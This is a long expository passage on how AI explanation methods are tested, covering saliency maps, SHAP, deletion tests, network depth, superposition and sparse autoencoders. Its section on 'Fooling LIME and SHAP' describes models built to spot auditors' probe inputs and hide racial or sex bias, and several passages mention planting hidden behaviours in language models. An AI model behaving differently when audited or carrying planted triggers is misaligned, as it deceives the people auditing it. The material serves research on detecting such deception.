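*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should compare every explanation with one from a randomised network. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond. The paper reports a similar result for a language model with random weights, which had learned nothing. A simple classifier trained on the model's activations for 300 film reviews could predict to some extent whether a review was positive. This was possible because activations carry information about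 the input words, even if the network does not use it.

### Planting a shortcut

A more demanding test is to train a network to rely on something irrelevant and see whether the explanation reveals it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of all the children in a data set who had not reached puberty, then trained a network to estimate bone age. To confirm that the network used the tag, they added tags to other X-rays and required it to switch its answer to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time. They compared it with a normal network that switched less than 10% of the time. They ran similar tests with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

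If the network relied on the tag in a tagged image, an ideal map would highlight only the tag. For the bone-age network, maps from gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image) and integrated gradients were moderately close to this ideal. They scored 0.65 to 0.67 on a scale of visual similarity where 1 means identical.

But the maps also highlighted the tag when the network ignored it. For the normal bone-age network, maps from the same three methods scored 0.46 to 0.56 for similarity to the ideal map of a network that used the tag. With plain gradients on the dog photographs, the normal network's maps matched that ideal better (0.76) than the maps of the network that used the tag (0.71). An engineer who saw the tag highlighted therefore could not conclude that the network used it.

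The methods did worse when the shortcut was a blurred background, which is harder to see than a tag. Concept activation vectors detected the tag and a pattern of stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts. The vectors raised fewer false alarms, but they also missed the blur.

In practice an engineer may not know what the shortcut is and may look only at images without it, where no heat map can highlight it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods are ineffective in this case, though their scores are less clear-cut. On untagged hand X-rays, the maps from the two networks had a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods, so the tag had changed something. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be able to detect unknown shortcuts. But a difference between two sets of maps does not identify the shortcut, and an engineer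 rarely has a clean network to compare with.

Looking for patterns across a whole data set may be more practical. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides every image into blocks, ranks the blocks by their attributions, and uses statistical tests to compare the rankings from three networks. Planted cues in language models give results similar to those from X-rays. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) found that integrated gradients clearly picked out a planted word but gave a more diffuse result for a cue that was not a word.

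### Deleting what the explanation highlights

A deletion test works on any network, whereas planted shortcuts require a specially trained one. The researcher removes the features with the highest scores and measures how far the output falls. If an explanation says that the word "refund" led a network to label an email as a complaint, deleting "refund" should lower the complaint score more than deleting most other words. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes this test and the reverse, which keeps only the top features and checks whether the output stays about the same.

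A photograph with grey holes in it is unlike anything in the network's training data, so the output may fall because the picture is strange, whether or not the missing part mattered. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes one remedy, which is to retrain the network with the supposedly important features removed. This makes the altered images normal for the new network, but the new network may have learned to use different features from the old one. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) is stricter and counts a deletion test as valid only if the model's training prepared it for that kind of alteration. A test with grey patches would therefore not be valid for most ordinary image classifiers.

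Many modern image networks are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. Some of these networks have the opposite problem and hardly react when a researcher masks part of the image. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 attribution methods on 10 networks and found that scores from a common deletion measure were indistinguishable from noise wherever the team could compute them. A companion study of 13 methods on eight networks, *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026), found that method rankings from older convolutional networks do not reliably carry over to transformers. A method that did well on a ResNet may therefore be a poor choice for a newer network.

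Both studies also checked whether the brightest part of each map fell on the labelled object. This is a poor test of faithfulness, because a faithful map would fail it if the network recognised a cow by the grass around it. The test can also be too easy to pass. In the *HiLRP* experiments, a map with the same bright spot in the middle of every image scored almost perfectly on data sets of large, centred objects.

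HiLRP is a new attribution method that passes the output score back through the network while keeping the total the same at every layer. On one network, it put the brightest point on the object 97% of the time, compared with 55% for Grad-CAM and its relatives. When earlier methods of this type were extended to newer transformers, their scores sometimes added up to zero or to several times the output, yet their maps still looked fine. HiLRP avoided both extremes, and its scores agreed well with estimated Shapley values. These results show that attribution can be made to work properly on new network designs. They are weaker evidence of faithfulness in general, because HiLRP was designed to preserve the total and Shapley values are themselves an attribution method.

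Tests on language models have also given good results. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces the prompt's influence through the text the model writes before its answer. In deletion tests with small Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on two question-answering data sets, this method beat simpler attributions in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. The average gain on mathematics problems was 16%. These gains are relative, so they do not show how much of the model's reasoning the scores captured.

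Deleting text is a weak test of explanations of a language model's output, because the model can draw many facts from either its input or its training. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) removed the sentences that an explanation had picked out as the basis for a passage. This had a limited effect for every method, since the models could still write plausible text from what they had learned in training. Deletion can therefore change little even when the explanation correctly identified the sentences a model used.

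A researcher can also alter a network's internal features instead of the prompt. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) did this for 116 internal features of a language model. The size of a feature's SHAP score had a correlation of 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of its measured effect, where 1 would be perfect. The scores predicted the direction of the effect no better than chance. The plain weights of a linear classifier predicted direction better, with a correlation of 0.41.

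### Disagreement between methods

As a simpler check, many practitioners run several methods and compare the explanations. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always did this and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One participant had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

The team then measured how much six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, disagreed. On a network that sorts news stories by topic, they compared each method's 11 highest-scoring words. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of those words appeared in the same position on both lists. On photographs, LIME and SHAP ranked patches of pixels almost identically, with a correlation of 0.90, but the rankings from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score individual pixels, were almost uncorrelated,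 at 0.001. When the researchers asked practitioners how they would resolve such conflicts, 86% of the answers were either an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or "don't know".

Most of these explanations could still be correct, because methods that disagree may be measuring different things. In the tests on tabular data, plain gradients always agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients always agreed with the product of gradient and input. The first pair measures sensitivity and the second measures contribution, so their results can differ and both be correct. Moshkovitz and colleagues likewise allow that the variety of methods may reflect real differences between tasks, though they add that users get little guidance on which to choose. This defence is sound, but it does not help a data scientist who wants to know which features "matter" and has no particular question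 in mind.

Agreement between explanation methods doesn't prove that they are faithful to the network, because two methods can share a flaw. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that different methods agree on how to explain them. That would spare practitioners conflicting explanations, but they would still have to test whether the shared explanation was right.

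Even a single method can give conflicting answers if the bank retrains its model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives the example of income and the debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated among borrowers. A trained model can rely on either one, so SHAP may rank income as the main factor in about half of the retrained models and the debt ratio in the rest. The paper reports unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets, mostly using decision trees rather than deep networks.

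The explanations differ because the models differ, and SHAP describes each model correctly. Caraker and colleagues give a computer-checked proof that no ranking of interchangeable features can match the individual model, stay the same after retraining and avoid ties all at once. Averaging over 25 or more models gives a stable ranking, but it ties these features. An applicant's refusal letter may correctly give her income as the reason, even though an equally accurate model trained on the same data would have refused her because of her debts.

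### Hiding a bias from LIME and SHAP

A company that wants to pass an audit might try to deceive the person who reads the explanation. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that discriminate on real cases but look harmless when an auditor examines them with these methods.

Their trick exploits the same weakness as deletion tests. LIME and SHAP probe a model with altered copies of a record, which often look unnatural because they may combine, for example, one person's age with another's criminal history. The researchers trained a detector to tell real records from altered ones. The system decides by race or sex alone when the detector classifies a record as real, and by an irrelevant decoy feature otherwise. The auditor's software therefore mostly tests the decoy rule, which is never used to decide a real case.

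Slack and colleagues tested this on records of criminal defendants in Florida, crime statistics for American communities, and German loan applications. The table shows the share of cases in which the decoy replaced race or sex as the top feature. The last column shows the share of real cases in which the model that fooled SHAP made the same decision as the openly biased one.

| Data | Fooled LIME | Fooled SHAP | Decisions kept when fooling SHAP |
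|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Loans | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The models that fooled LIME kept all of their biased decisions. SHAP was harder to fool. The detector mistook some real records for altered ones, so the company would have had to give up as many as a quarter of the decisions it wanted. With two decoy features instead of one, the attack kept race from ranking first in the explanations for only 67% of defendants.

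Researchers have since proposed defences, such as *SHLIME* (2025). An auditor could also change only the race on real records and run the model again. Many of those records would still look real, so the results would probably reveal that the model uses race. But an auditor who relies on the standard software cannot tell from the scores alone that the model behaves differently during the test.

### The impossibility theorem

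A user can go wrong in a similar way even when no one is deceiving them. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), which PNAS published in 2024. Their theorem is about questions of what a model would do if one feature changed, such as whether a higher income would raise a particular applicant's score or whether the network reacts at all to the watermark on an X-ray.

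The theorem applies to attribution methods that meet two conditions. First, the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. Second, if a model adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature gets the score its effect would get alone. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

Two more assumptions concern the data and the model. The feature must be able to vary around its current value, and the baseline must include values further away. The network must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the current input with straight-line behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary ReLU networks of reasonable size can do this.

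Now suppose a user sees only the scores and has to decide whether the output rises or falls as income goes up. Let Spec be the chance that she recognises a rising model and Sens the chance that she recognises a falling one, each for the model on which she does worst. The theorem states that

$$\mathrm{Spec} + \mathrm{Sens} \le 1$$

Tossing a coin gives her a half for each, which already adds up to 1. So she has no guarantee of doing better than a guess, however she reads the scores.

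Suppose a network looks only at income. It outputs 0.7 for an applicant who earns 40,000 euros and 0.2 for the baseline, a person who earns 20,000. Income is the only feature, so it gets the whole difference, 0.5, as its score. The network's output could still be rising at 40,000 euros, or it could have peaked at 38,000 and be falling. Income scores 0.5 in both cases, so the applicant cannot tell from the score whether a raise would help her.

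Bilodeau and colleagues show that such a pair exists for any score and any two kinds of behaviour near the input. However the network behaves near the applicant, one can adjust its behaviour far away to produce the desired score. Extra features don't prevent this, because if a network ignores every feature except income, the second condition reduces the calculation to the one above.

This result covers the worst case, and training might never produce the awkward networks. The team therefore trained ten small networks on each of eight standard data sets and asked the same kinds of question about them. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the five tabular data sets. On the three image sets, every method performed close to chance, though those questions concerned single pixels, which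 few users would ask about.

### Choosing the question first

The theorem does not cover plain gradients, LIME or Grad-CAM. The score of 0.5 is still correct as a share of the difference from the baseline, and the user is wrong only in reading it as a prediction. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists this kind of mismatch, between what a method measures and what its user claims, as a separate failure from statistical error or a badly fitting explanation.

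Some methods reliably answer a narrower question. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always reveals whether a model is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scoring features one at a time fails even for some very simple models with correlated features, but that scoring them in groups can succeed.

The user can also skip attribution and test the network directly. To find out whether it reacts to a watermark, she can change the watermark many times and watch the output. For a watermark of ten pixels, and a network whose output cannot change too abruptly, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a sensitive network more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. That is four times as many runs as a LIME explanation with 5,000 copies needs. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features,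 so the test is practical only when the user already suspects a few particular features.

*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) shows how much a precise question can help in a related kind of attribution, which scores training examples instead of input features. The researchers planted a hidden behaviour in a language model through some of its training examples and then tried to find those examples. When they scored examples by their effect on the model's overall error, the ranking reached 0.48, where 1 is perfect. When they used the same method to score each example's effect on the planted answer itself, it reached 0.87. When they removed the top-ranked 10% of examples and retrained the model, the planted behaviour's success rate fell from 81% to about 5%, and the model did its normal task almost as well as before.

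## Does having more layers make a network harder to explain?

SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than chance even on small networks, so great depth cannot be the main cause of their failures. Still, people often blame the number of layers, and they have a reasonable argument. *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (2025), which builds networks out of logical rules, notes that the concepts in the first layer are easy to interpret because their definitions use the input features directly. Each later layer combines concepts from the layer before it, so the definitions become more and more indirect. The networks in that paper therefore have only two layers of concepts.

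This argument assumes that every layer builds new concepts out of the previous layer's, and that a person must work back through all the definitions to understand the result. Both assumptions can be false, and the number of layers is a poor guide to how hard a network is to explain.

### Noisy gradients

Gradients are much more useful if they are similar for similar inputs, because otherwise a saliency map for one photograph doesn't help explain the network's output for the next photograph of the same scene.

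In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied how depth affects gradients in untrained networks that turn one number into another. Each layer had 200 ReLU neurons with random weights, and they computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually from each input to the next. In a plain network of 24 layers, it changed so erratically that the gradient at one input was almost no help in predicting the gradient at the next.

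For a typical pair of inputs, the team proved that the correlation between the two gradients depends on the number of layers $L$ as follows:

$$\text{plain: } \frac{1}{2^L} \qquad \text{skip connections: } \left(\frac{3}{4}\right)^L \qquad \text{skip connections and rescaling: about } \frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{L}}$$

The first formula comes from counting the chains of active neurons that lead to the output. A gradient adds up the effects of all these chains. For a typical pair of inputs, half of the neurons that are active for the first are also active for the second. Each layer therefore halves the share of chains that the two inputs have in common, and after ten layers they share about one in a thousand.

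Skip connections slow this decline, and they slow it much more when the network also rescales its activations at every layer (batch normalization). The $\beta$ in the third formula is a factor that shrinks each layer's correction. For a network of 100 layers, the theory predicts a correlation of 0.7 if $\beta$ is 0.1, 0.1 if $\beta$ is 1, and one indistinguishable from zero without skip connections. Balduzzi and colleagues found the same pattern in image networks of up to 50 layers.

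Depth matters here, but the proofs cover only untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the noise. The noise also requires nonlinear functions, because a linear network of any depth has the same gradient everywhere. It also depends on the size of each layer's correction. In one design, the corrections shrink as layers are added, and the correlation settles at about 0.6. By this measure, a thousand layers that each do very little are easier to describe than ten plain layers that each do a lot. Most very deep networks have skip connections and some form of normalization, so they are closer to the easier case.

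### Counting routes

Skip connections make gradients less noisy, but they also multiply the routes that information can take. For a network with two blocks, the output is

$$y_2 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big)$$

where $y_0$ is the input, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the calculations inside the blocks. Information can bypass both blocks, go through either one, or go through both, which makes four routes. Each further block doubles the number. The 252 sublayers of Llama 3.1 405B therefore allow $2^{252}$ routes, or about $7 \times 10^{75}$. Nobody could ever inspect them all, and it is tempting to conclude that nobody could ever explain the network.

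But a linear network with 252 layers and skip connections has just as many routes. Take a tiny version with three layers, which add 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 times their input to it. The eight routes contribute 1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.02, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.01, for a total of 1.98. The same total comes from multiplying 1.1 by 1.2 by 1.5, so all the network does is multiply its input by 1.98. In a full-sized linear network, a single matrix $M$ takes the place of that number:

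$$M = (I + A_{252})\cdots(I + A_2)(I + A_1)$$

Each $A_k$ contains one layer's weights, and $I$ is the skip connection. One matrix replaces all $7 \times 10^{75}$ routes, so the number of routes cannot be what makes a network hard to explain. Real networks are harder to explain because their nonlinear functions keep the layers from being merged this way.

The routes in a real network also differ greatly in importance. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, trained an image classifier with 54 blocks (110 layers). More than 95% of its routes pass through 19 to 35 blocks. To measure how much the routes of each length contributed, they sent gradients backwards through randomly chosen blocks and used the skip connections to bypass the rest. The gradient shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks on the route. Almost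 all of the total gradient came from routes of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all routes. That is still about 80 trillion routes, too many for a person to examine one by one.

Experiments by Veit and colleagues suggest that a residual network is less like one long chain of reasoning than its depth implies. Removing a single block usually made no noticeable difference, while removing any layer from a plain 15-layer network reduced its accuracy to chance. They also trained a residual network using only 23 randomly chosen blocks at each step, so that training relied on short routes. It mislabelled 5.96% of test images, compared with 6.10% after normal training, a difference that was not statistically significant. They compare such a network to an ensemble, a group of shallower networks whose outputs are combined. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016) adds that this ensemble's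 behaviour changes and that it keeps the advantages of depth.

Designers can also make a network wider instead of deeper. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) describes a 14-layer network with ten parallel branches in each block. Its error was 6.42%, almost the same as the 6.37% of a 110-layer network with the same number of weights. The 14-layer network is unlikely to be far easier to explain, which suggests that depth isn't the main obstacle. It has just as many weights, and anyone tracing its calculations would have to follow ten branches in every block.

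### How long the answers take to compute

A network could also be hard to explain because calculating the explanation takes too long. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares three kinds of model that take yes/no features and make a yes/no decision. In the table, "fast" means the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size, and "hard" means no known method is fast in every case. The terms in brackets are the standard names for the classes of difficulty.

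| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would reverse the decision? | Fast | Fast | Hard (NP-complete) |
| What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees the decision? | Hard (NP-complete) | Fast | Harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| Does this set of facts guarantee the decision? | Fast | Fast | Hard (coNP-complete) |
| How many inputs that share these facts would get a yes? | Fast | Hard (#P-complete) | Hard (#P-complete) |

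To answer the first question, software must find the smallest counterfactual explanation, which is the smallest set of features that would change the decision if flipped. For a linear model, it can rank the features by how strongly each supports the decision, then flip them one by one, starting with the strongest, until the decision changes. In a network, flipping one feature can alter the effect of another, so the software may have to try combinations. With 60 yes/no features, there are about $10^{18}$ combinations.

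The proofs that these questions are hard already work for networks with only a few layers, so the classes in the table cannot separate shallow networks from deep ones. Barceló and colleagues therefore used a finer theory, which treats the number of features to flip as small compared with the network. If an unproved assumption of that theory is right, finding the smallest change is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. The same result separates networks with $3t+3$ layers from networks with $9t+27$, for any whole number $t$ from 1 upwards. With $t = 83$, for example, it separates 252 layers from 774. Under that assumption, depth does add difficulty, but the result shows this only across large gaps in depth, and only for plain networks whose weights have a limited number of digits.

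A network's width, the number of neurons per layer, may matter more than its number of layers. In *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025) studied exact SHAP scores for networks in which every weight and activation is either −1 or +1. Computing the scores remains hard even if the number of layers is fixed, but if the width is fixed, the time needed grows only as a power of the network's size. This helps little with large language models, which are thousands of neurons wide.

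All of these results concern worst cases and exact answers, whereas practical software uses approximations. They also measure how much work a computer must do, not how well a person understands the result. A linear model with 10,000 weights is easy for a computer to analyse, but few people could take in the result. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their notion of interpretability is the right one. The answer also depends on which question is asked about the model, and one question is hard to answer even for a decision tree, a textbook example of an interpretable model.

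### What a short explanation leaves out

Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, argues from a model's size, whatever its shape. Research on explanations has repeatedly found that too much information overwhelms people, so explanations cannot grow much as models do. Each explanation therefore has to compress more and loses more detail. A fifty-word explanation of Llama 3.1 405B has to summarise about fifty times as many weights as a fifty-word explanation of the 8B version. Pictures can convey more than words in some fields, but any given form of explanation still has to compress more as the model grows. Sarkar concludes that explainability may never catch up with model complexity.

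The natural reply, much of which Sarkar accepts, is that good explanations leave things out, as Miller found. An employee can explain why she was late by saying that her bus never came and she had to walk, without describing what her neurons were doing. On this view, an omission does harm only if the missing detail would have changed the answer.

Whether a short explanation of a network's score works depends on how many features account for most of that score. Suppose a bank's network uses 1,000 features. If income accounts for 90% of the difference between an applicant's score and the baseline, one line about her income is a good explanation, even if the network has hundreds of layers. But if every feature accounts for 0.1%, any list short enough to read will leave out nearly all of the difference, even for a network with only one layer. Researchers can use deletion tests to find out which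 case they face.

The reply does not answer Sarkar's second point, which is about training data. Weights and activations show how a model reaches its output, but not why training produced those weights. Sarkar compares explaining a model by these alone to explaining a river's course by the motion of its water, without mentioning the valley. The training data are often secret, and too large to read anyway. ImageNet has about 14 million images, and at 30 seconds per image, fifty people would need nearly 300 working days to check the labels. A two-layer network trained on the same images would raise the same problem.

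### Are larger vision networks harder to read?

Most of the arguments so far have been theoretical, but Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether people could understand individual units, such as neurons, in nine vision networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that barely did. They then had to say which of two new photographs would activate it more, so guessing would be right half the time.

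When the examples were real photographs, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. None of the networks was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest. DenseNet-201 has about four times as many layers as ResNet-50, and WideResNet-50 has wider layers, but neither change made a practically important difference.

In most of the networks, units in late layers were about as understandable as units in early layers. In the two exceptions, later layers were *easier* to understand than early ones. These two networks had trained on 400 million images from the web instead of about a million from ImageNet. Versions with the same design that had trained on ImageNet showed a much weaker trend, which suggests that the training data caused the trend.

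The 80% figure overstates how understandable all these networks are. In two of them, the researchers replaced the most extreme test photographs with slightly less extreme ones, and people did much worse. Participants had apparently learned to recognise the images that activate a unit most strongly without understanding how it responded to others.

The comparisons between networks are also in doubt. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the test with uninformative photographs in place of the strongly activating examples. People should have scored 50%, but they scored 60% for ResNet-50 and 54% for a vision transformer, presumably because they could rule out one answer using the images that barely activated the unit. In the original study, people scored 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer, but the transformer comes out ahead when the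 scores are measured from these new baselines.

Colin and colleagues then designed a test without this shortcut. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into internal features, and asked people to click on the part of a new photograph where they expected a feature to respond. On a scale where 50 is chance, an ordinary transformer trained on labelled images scored 86, and four general-purpose networks of the same size scored between 71 and 80. All five have twelve blocks, so the gap must come mainly from how they were trained. The networks differ in both training data and training goal, so the study cannot determine which was responsible. An ordinary transformer with twelve blocks and half the width scored 80, so in this one pair the wider network was easier to interpret.

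The less readable networks were not generally more capable, since the readability scores did not correlate with how well the networks performed on other tasks. People did better with networks whose features respond to small, well-defined parts of an image.

### How language models use their layers

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, gave school mathematics problems to Llama 3.1 70B, a language model with 80 blocks. They then ran the model again with one block skipped and measured how much the contributions of later blocks changed. Skipping a block in the first half often changed them a great deal. Skipping one in the second half had little effect on later blocks, though it did affect the model's prediction of the next token. The second half of the network seems mostly to adjust next-token probabilities, without building new concepts for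 later blocks to use.

The model also did not use more of its depth for harder mathematics problems or for questions that required combining more facts. Csordás and colleagues compared two separately trained Qwen 2.5 models, one with 28 blocks and one with 48. They used a simple linear formula to predict the activations of each block in the larger model from those of each block in the smaller one. The predictions were most accurate between blocks at the same relative position, as if the larger model were a stretched version of the smaller one.

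These findings weaken the argument that every layer adds another level of definitions. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) calls that picture compositional assembly and contrasts it with one in which layers refine the same result in small steps. If a model's layers mostly refine a result, one description may cover many of them. But this may not hold for every network. When Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on mathematics alone, later steps of a calculation used more depth.

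In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) extended the analysis to Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes. They looked for the point at which layers stop replacing old information and start strengthening it. In one set of tests, this change came after about 16 of the 28 blocks in the smallest model and about 43 of the 64 in the largest. The share stays roughly stable, but the number of blocks that build something new grows, so larger models give an explainer more to cover. Models trained to write long chains of thought used no more of their depth than the others.

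Such numbers depend heavily on the measure. Hu and colleagues also decoded a prediction from each block and checked when it began to resemble the final one. By that measure, the largest model needs about 60 of its 64 blocks. They acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable.

Studies that remove layers disagree in a similar way. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026) cites work in which some models could lose up to half their layers, and *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) attributes the redundancy to the architecture, not to a fault in training. But *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) found that, apart from the first layer, removing a deeper layer did more damage. The choice of test may explain much of the disagreement. That study measured how well the model predicted text, which depends on exact probabilities. A multiple-choice test only requires the right answer to score highest,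 so a model can pass it without the final adjustments. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) likewise reports that in Llama and Qwen models, which layers look redundant can change substantially with the goal used to identify them.

Someone explaining a network cannot safely ignore a layer just because removing it barely changes a benchmark score. A layer that changes one answer in a thousand will look redundant on average, but it matters to the person who received that answer. *Write Back the Δ* (2026) makes the related point that layers which contribute less may still compute something useful.

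### Harder rules

A network can also be hard to explain because the rule it has learned is complicated. *Pando* (2026) tests explanation tools on models whose decisions follow a known decision tree, so the researchers can vary the rule. When the tree had one level, most of the agents that tried to predict the model's decisions were right more than 95% of the time. With four levels, accuracy fell to between 57% and 61% for every method.

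Agents with gradient-based tools were better at identifying which facts the rule used than agents that saw only examples of the model's decisions, and their lead widened from 6 to 23 percentage points as the rule grew. But they could not recover the exact thresholds. In a case like the bank's, such tools might correctly identify an applicant's income and debts as the deciding facts, but not how much more she would have to earn.

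## Can researchers read the network's internal parts instead?

Knowing which facts a model used does not reveal how it combined them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find the rule for combining them by studying a network's neurons and the connections between them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes this as reverse-engineering what a network has learned into algorithms and concepts that people can understand. A researcher who suspects that a neuron detects stripes can look at the images that activate it, follow its connections to later neurons, and switch it off to see whether the network stops recognising zebras. Researchers call a group of connected neurons that performs one identifiable task a circuit.

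An explanation built from circuits would describe the steps between input and output, and a researcher could test each step separately. But this only works if people can understand the circuits' parts, and for years most neurons did not seem understandable.

### The neuron that responded to cats and cars

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) recounts that the field began with an attempt to reverse-engineer InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. To find out what a neuron detects, researchers collected the photographs that activated it most. They also generated images by starting from random noise and using gradients to adjust the pixels to maximize the neuron's activation.

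The photographs and the generated images both suggested that many neurons in the early layers responded to something simple, such as a curve. Neuron 55 in a late layer, 4e, responded strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which seem unrelated. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) made this kind of neuron famous and also described a circuit in which the signal for "car" seemed to spread into a group of neurons for dogs.

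Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it has several apparently unrelated roles. If neuron 55 is active while the network classifies a photograph, it could be contributing evidence of a cat or of a car, and its activation does not show which.

### Storing more concepts than there are neurons

The usual explanation for such neurons was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping unrelated ones. Suppose a layer has only two activations and has to record three concepts. It can give each concept its own direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

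$$\text{cat} = (1,\,0), \qquad \text{car} = (-0.5,\,0.87), \qquad \text{tree} = (-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

To check for a concept, a later neuron multiplies the two activations by that concept's two numbers and adds the results. If the photograph contains only a cat, the activations are (1, 0). The check for "cat" gives 1, and the checks for "car" and "tree" both give −0.5, which a ReLU turns into zero. All three checks are right, although the layer has only two activations.

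If the photograph contains a cat and a car, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the check for each concept gives only 0.5. The scheme therefore works well only if the concepts rarely occur together. With more activations, many more directions fit with little overlap. Llama 3.1 405B passes 16,384 numbers between blocks, and two random directions in that space typically overlap by about 0.8%, compared with 50% in the example.

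Someone who looked only at the first activation would see it rise for cats and fall for cars and trees. The concepts that share an activation don't need to have anything in common, because the network could have arranged them in many other ways that work equally well. If real networks are like this, researchers can't understand them by studying one neuron at a time.

But a mixed neuron does not prove superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three other possible causes. In one, the network stores concepts along directions that don't overlap but don't line up with its neurons. For example, "cat" might raise both of two neurons, while "car" raises one and lowers the other. Both neurons look mixed, but they hold only two concepts between them, which the network could tell apart perfectly.

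### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts overlap across neurons, researchers have to separate them before they can study them. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, the kind of second network that Colin and colleagues used on vision models. Its training keeps most internal features inactive at any one time, and it works in two steps:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

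Here $x$ contains one layer's activations for one token, and $f$ contains the strengths of the internal features, which usually far outnumber the activations. The second step tries to rebuild the original activations from the features, and $\hat{x}$ is the result. The researchers run the language model on a large amount of text, record the activations, and adjust the autoencoder's weights ($W_e$, $W_d$) and biases ($b_e$, $b_d$) to make this loss as small as possible on average:

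$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second adds up the strengths of the features, so minimising it favours using few of them. Training usually fixes the length of each column of $W_d$, because otherwise it could lower the penalty by making every feature weaker and $W_d$ larger. After training, a person or another language model reads the texts that activate each feature most strongly and writes a label for it.

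The researcher chooses $\lambda$, and the choice affects what the autoencoder finds, even when the language model stays the same. Suppose the autoencoder could describe some activations with two features of strength 3 and 1, leaving a squared error of 0.5, or with ten features whose strengths add up to 8, leaving no error. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the loss is 0.9 for the short description and 0.8 for the long one, so training favours the long one. If $\lambda$ is 0.2, the losses are 1.3 and 1.6, so training favours the short one.

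Sparse autoencoders have had some successes. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* used them to split some of that network's mixed neurons into features with a more consistent meaning. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that they can also produce plausible features for a network with random weights, so a clear label doesn't prove that the network learned anything. A feature may also have no clear label. The discussion of *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* raises the possibility that a network works mainly with features people would find very hard to understand.

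### Tracing a single answer

A list of features still does not show how the model arrived at a particular output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used attribution graphs to investigate this. An attribution graph shows which features were active on one prompt and how much each contributed to the next.

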